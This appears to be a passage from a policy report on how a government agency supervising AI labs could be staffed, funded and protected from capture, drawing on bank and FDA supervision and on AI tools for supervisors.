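| Work | People and time | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Four full examinations of one topic each | Six people for eight weeks | 192 |
| Reviews of six new models | Four people for three weeks | 72 |
| Reading logs and reports, and regular meetings | Four people all year | 160 |
| Following up repairs | Two people all year | 80 |
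| Two investigations of incidents | Five people for six weeks | 60 |
| Total | | 564 |

If holidays and training leave each person 40 weeks a year for this work, the lab needs 564 / 40, or about 14 people, plus a leader. That is the bottom of the Federal Reserve's range. The durations are guesses, but changing any one of them would not change the total much. Doubling the number of new models, for example, would add fewer than two people.

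A government could start with smaller teams. METR and Redwood's three exercises took about 13 person-weeks in all, less than a week's work for a team of 18. Seven people for each lab would make a body of 42, about the size of the EU AI Office's safety unit. Each team would have 280 person-weeks a year, enough for two full examinations, reviews of all six models and two incident investigations, with 52 person-weeks left over. A team this small could not follow its lab day by day, so it would probably miss problems that arose between examinations.

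### Dedicated teams and fresh eyes

A dedicated team learns a company's systems and knows whom to ask. Rein found that many weaknesses at Anthropic were very hard to spot without that knowledge. Tarullo thinks the Federal Reserve's arrangement for the eight largest banks is better placed to find hidden risks than its supervision of other banks. That arrangement combines dedicated teams with committees where supervisors can raise a worry informally, sometimes before they mention it to the bank. A supervisor who turns out to be wrong then loses less than one who has already sent the bank a formal notice. However, some participants told Tarullo that the system had become rigid even before the recent cuts.

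The usual way to keep supervisors from growing too familiar with a company is to rotate them. Wills's longer article lists several remedies for regulatory capture, including moving supervisors to another company at least every five years. This rule might affect few people. If 22% of staff left each year, as in the FDA's main pool of investigators, only 29% of recruits would still be there after five years (0.78^5). With that much turnover, the agency would have plenty of new staff but too few who remembered what the labs had promised the year before.

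A better protection may be to send in colleagues from other teams now and then. In the FDA's device inspections, an inspector's repeat visits were associated with more recalls only when no colleague had visited in between. An AI agency could do this through what bank supervisors call horizontal examinations, in which one group examines the same topic at every company. For example, six engineers might spend a few months comparing how all the labs isolate their test environments. Each lab would be examined by new people without breaking up the agency's regular team there, and the engineers could see which lab was out of line with the others. According to Tarullo, the Federal Reserve has restricted these examinations since April 2026 by requiring its supervisors to get specific approval for each one.

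A team also needs a balance of generalists and specialists. At SVB, a larger team that included specialists found basic weaknesses in liquidity management that a generalist examiner had missed. But specialists have gaps too. Desai observes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and auditors know how to assess controls and evidence, but neither background qualifies a person to judge a whole system. Half of the suggested team are therefore technical specialists. A body that could afford only seven people per lab might keep four or five of them technical and share the lawyer and auditors between labs, since those roles are easier to fill at short notice.

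### Pay, fees and turnover

If each of the 153 staff costs $400,000 a year, including benefits and office space, staffing would cost about $61 million a year. The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of computing, so one inquiry of that size at each lab every quarter would add $9.6 million a year. The total would be about $71 million a year, or roughly $12 million per lab.

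For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, $12 million is 0.06% of revenue, but for one with $500 million it would be 2.4%. A fee proportional to revenue would therefore be fairer than a flat one, and bank regulators commonly charge such fees. A compulsory fee is safer than an audit fee because the company can't withhold it from an inspector it dislikes. It also makes the agency less dependent on a legislature that might cut its budget after a complaint from industry. But if one large company paid half the fees, the agency might worry about driving it abroad, so the government could guarantee part of the agency's budget.

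Matching industry salaries by paying the 54 technical specialists in the six teams $1 million each instead of $400,000 would add $32 million to the yearly bill, or a little over $5 million per company. The obstacle is political rather than financial, since the US president earns $400,000 a year and few legislators would vote to pay an inspector more. Wills thinks agencies can partly make up for lower pay by offering a chance to serve the public and real decision-making power. AISI's recruitment gives this some support, although AISI also pays above normal civil service rates.

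Retention may matter more than the number of staff. If the agency lost staff as fast as the FDA and replaced them all, only about 66 of the 108 people in the six teams would have at least two years' experience. If it could cut departures to 10% a year, about 87 would, a gain of more than 20 experienced inspectors without any new posts. Higher pay for people in their third year might achieve more than a signing bonus.

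Some scholars have suggested paying bank supervisors a bonus tied to the market price of the shares and debt of the banks they supervise. Tarullo doubts this would work. Market prices can't reflect dangers a bank has hidden, a bank may fail long after a supervisor has moved on, and nobody can say how much one member of a team contributed. The idea would be even worse for AI, because a lab's share price might rise when it skipped safety tests to release a model sooner.

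### The revolving door

Inspectors who hope to work for the labs later may go easy on them now. The economist Edward Kane made a related argument about the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. As Tarullo summarises it, supervisors wanted to protect their reputations so they could get well-paid jobs after government, and so kept failing banks open until they had left. Tarullo finds this less convincing for ordinary supervision. When a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund a large sum, the regulator's inspector general must investigate and usually blames the supervisors at least in part. Supervisors who care about their reputations therefore have a reason to be strict while a bank is still healthy. Kane also did not distinguish between agency leaders, who know that their terms will end, and ordinary examiners, who may plan to stay.

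In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi tested whether banks reward lenient supervisors with jobs, using published CVs to trace moves between banking regulators and private employers. More people both joined and left the regulators when enforcement was intense, whereas banks that rewarded leniency might be expected to hire more supervisors when enforcement was slack. Lucca and his colleagues concluded that the evidence better fits "regulatory schooling", in which banks hire former supervisors for their knowledge of the rules, which banks need most when enforcement is strict.

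On this view, the prospect of an outside job can encourage examiners to be strict, because those who know the rules well and apply them firmly become more valuable to banks. It could also give examiners a reason to prefer complicated rules that only they understand. The study tracks staff movements rather than individual decisions, so it can't rule out that some examiners did favours for future employers. But Agarwal and colleagues, who compared state and federal examiners, also found no sign that the hope of a job explained leniency.

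These findings may not carry over to AI. Banks hire examiners mostly for their knowledge of regulation, but a lab might want an inspector for their engineering skills, which it would value whether or not the inspector had been strict. The pay gap is also larger, and there are only a handful of likely employers. Inspectors who come from a lab may still own its shares. The agency should require them to sell those shares before they start, or at least not assign them to inspect that lab.

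A cooling-off period, during which former inspectors can't join a company they supervised, would protect against the worst cases but could discourage good recruits. For an engineer who could earn $1 million a year at a lab or $300,000 elsewhere, a two-year ban on joining any lab would cost $1.4 million. To offset this over a four-year stay, the agency would have to pay another $350,000 a year. A ban that covered only the lab they had inspected would leave them several other possible employers. Evidence from banks suggests that this narrower ban would be enough for most staff, with a longer and wider one for the few who decide on sanctions.

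### Who decides on the penalty

An inspector may find it hard to recommend a large fine after working beside a company's engineers for a year, or too easy after a bitter argument with them. The agency can protect against both biases by having other officials decide on sanctions, as the FDA does. This would also give companies some defence against arbitrary treatment, because the inspectors would have to convince colleagues who had never dealt with the company.

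But the separation can lead to findings being buried. Tarullo reports that supervisors try hard to avoid having a recommendation rejected, partly because a bank that learns of the rejection may start to ignore them. Some may stop making recommendations that could be rejected. After the bank failures of 2023, GAO suggested a clearer procedure for escalating problems. A good procedure would name the officials who review a recommendation and give them a deadline, so that anyone could later find out who had failed to act. Tarullo expects only a small improvement from this, though it would require few resources.

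Normal deadlines would be too slow in an emergency. The team leader could have the power to order a short suspension, perhaps 72 hours, while the officials responsible for sanctions meet. A company could lose a lot of money in that time, so the leader should have to give written reasons, and a court should be able to review them afterwards.

### AI tools for supervisors

Inspectors at a lab would have far more material than they could read. Bank supervisors have a milder version of this problem, and American Banker's *Financial regulators need to build ethics into their AI systems* reports that 67% of supervisory agencies are "deploying, piloting or exploring" AI. That figure may include agencies that have barely begun to consider it. S&P Global's *Closing the gap*, based partly on interviews with senior officials, found that financial supervisors lack suitable data, infrastructure and skilled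 people, and that their institutions slow them down. An agency with AI tools would therefore still have to compete for engineers.

Tarullo considers AI the most promising long-term reform, after finding the alternatives too weak or too expensive. He imagines an agency-owned model that would learn from banks' reports, confidential supervisory records and outside assessments, and flag anything unusual. Supervisors would have to investigate and report on each flag, and their superiors would have to record whether they agreed. Examiners may keep quiet about a worry that isn't on the official list because raising it could hurt their careers, a risk that wouldn't affect what the software flags. Tarullo admits that the proposal is speculative and would need trial runs.

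One of Tarullo's examples suggests that detecting a problem may be easier than getting someone to act on it. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed, a model used by Federal Reserve staff in Washington had indicated a possible liquidity problem at the bank. Nobody followed up, and the public record doesn't include the reason. Better software might have produced a clearer warning, but someone would still have had to act on it. The most valuable part of Tarullo's plan may be the written record of who dismissed a warning, which agencies could introduce now without any AI.

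Hsu is more confident. In *The New AI Jobs in Supervision*, he predicts that AI agents will shorten examinations and monitor banks lightly between them. He expects agencies to need three new roles. "Integrators" are experienced supervisors who teach the systems how the agency works in practice, including which data sources to distrust. He thinks the staff who are most sceptical of AI at first may do this best, because they have seen the most unusual cases. "Builders" are examiners who use AI to write their own software in days instead of waiting months for the IT department. "Trust engineers" test the agency's systems for mistakes and protect them from attack.

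His evidence is thin. He asked Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate how far AI could take over various supervisory tasks, so the estimate of AI's abilities came from one of the AI industry's own products. He also cites two Stanford researchers, who estimated that AI could assist with about half of the work at the Federal Reserve. But he observes that trust engineers would have much the same skills as people who supervise banks' use of AI. This is helpful for an AI safety body, because its engineers could test both its own tools and the labs' models.

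AI tools could save a lot of reading time. If they halved the time that the team overseeing a lab spends on full examinations and on routine reading and meetings, the team would save 176 of its 564 person-weeks and would need about ten people instead of 14. Some of those people would have to check the tools, given the mistakes that AI agents made in the Hugging Face inquiry. An AI safety body would also have to choose between a somewhat weaker open model and a tool from a lab that it inspects, whereas a bank supervisor can buy its software from a company it doesn't supervise.

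Companies will use AI for compliance as well. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect future systems to run safety tests, write reports, watch for incidents and notify regulators at low cost. They propose "automatability triggers", under which a regulation takes effect only when AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. O'Keefe and Frazier usually disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, so a trigger might appeal to legislators who disagree about the risks. But a dangerous model could appear before the trigger is met, and somebody would have to decide when AI is good enough at compliance.

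They also suggest that a company's proper use of such tools could count as evidence that it complies. An inspector should be careful about this, because TD Bank's monitoring software left most of the bank's transactions unmonitored. The inspector would need to know what the tool checks, who can change its settings and how often it misses breaches planted to test it.

O'Keefe and Frazier argue that automated compliance works best if regulators responsibly automate their own work too. If a lab can produce a thousand-page report in an afternoon, a team of 18 people who read everything themselves will soon fall behind. Asking for the underlying logs in a standard format would be better than asking for shorter reports, because the agency's own software could check them.
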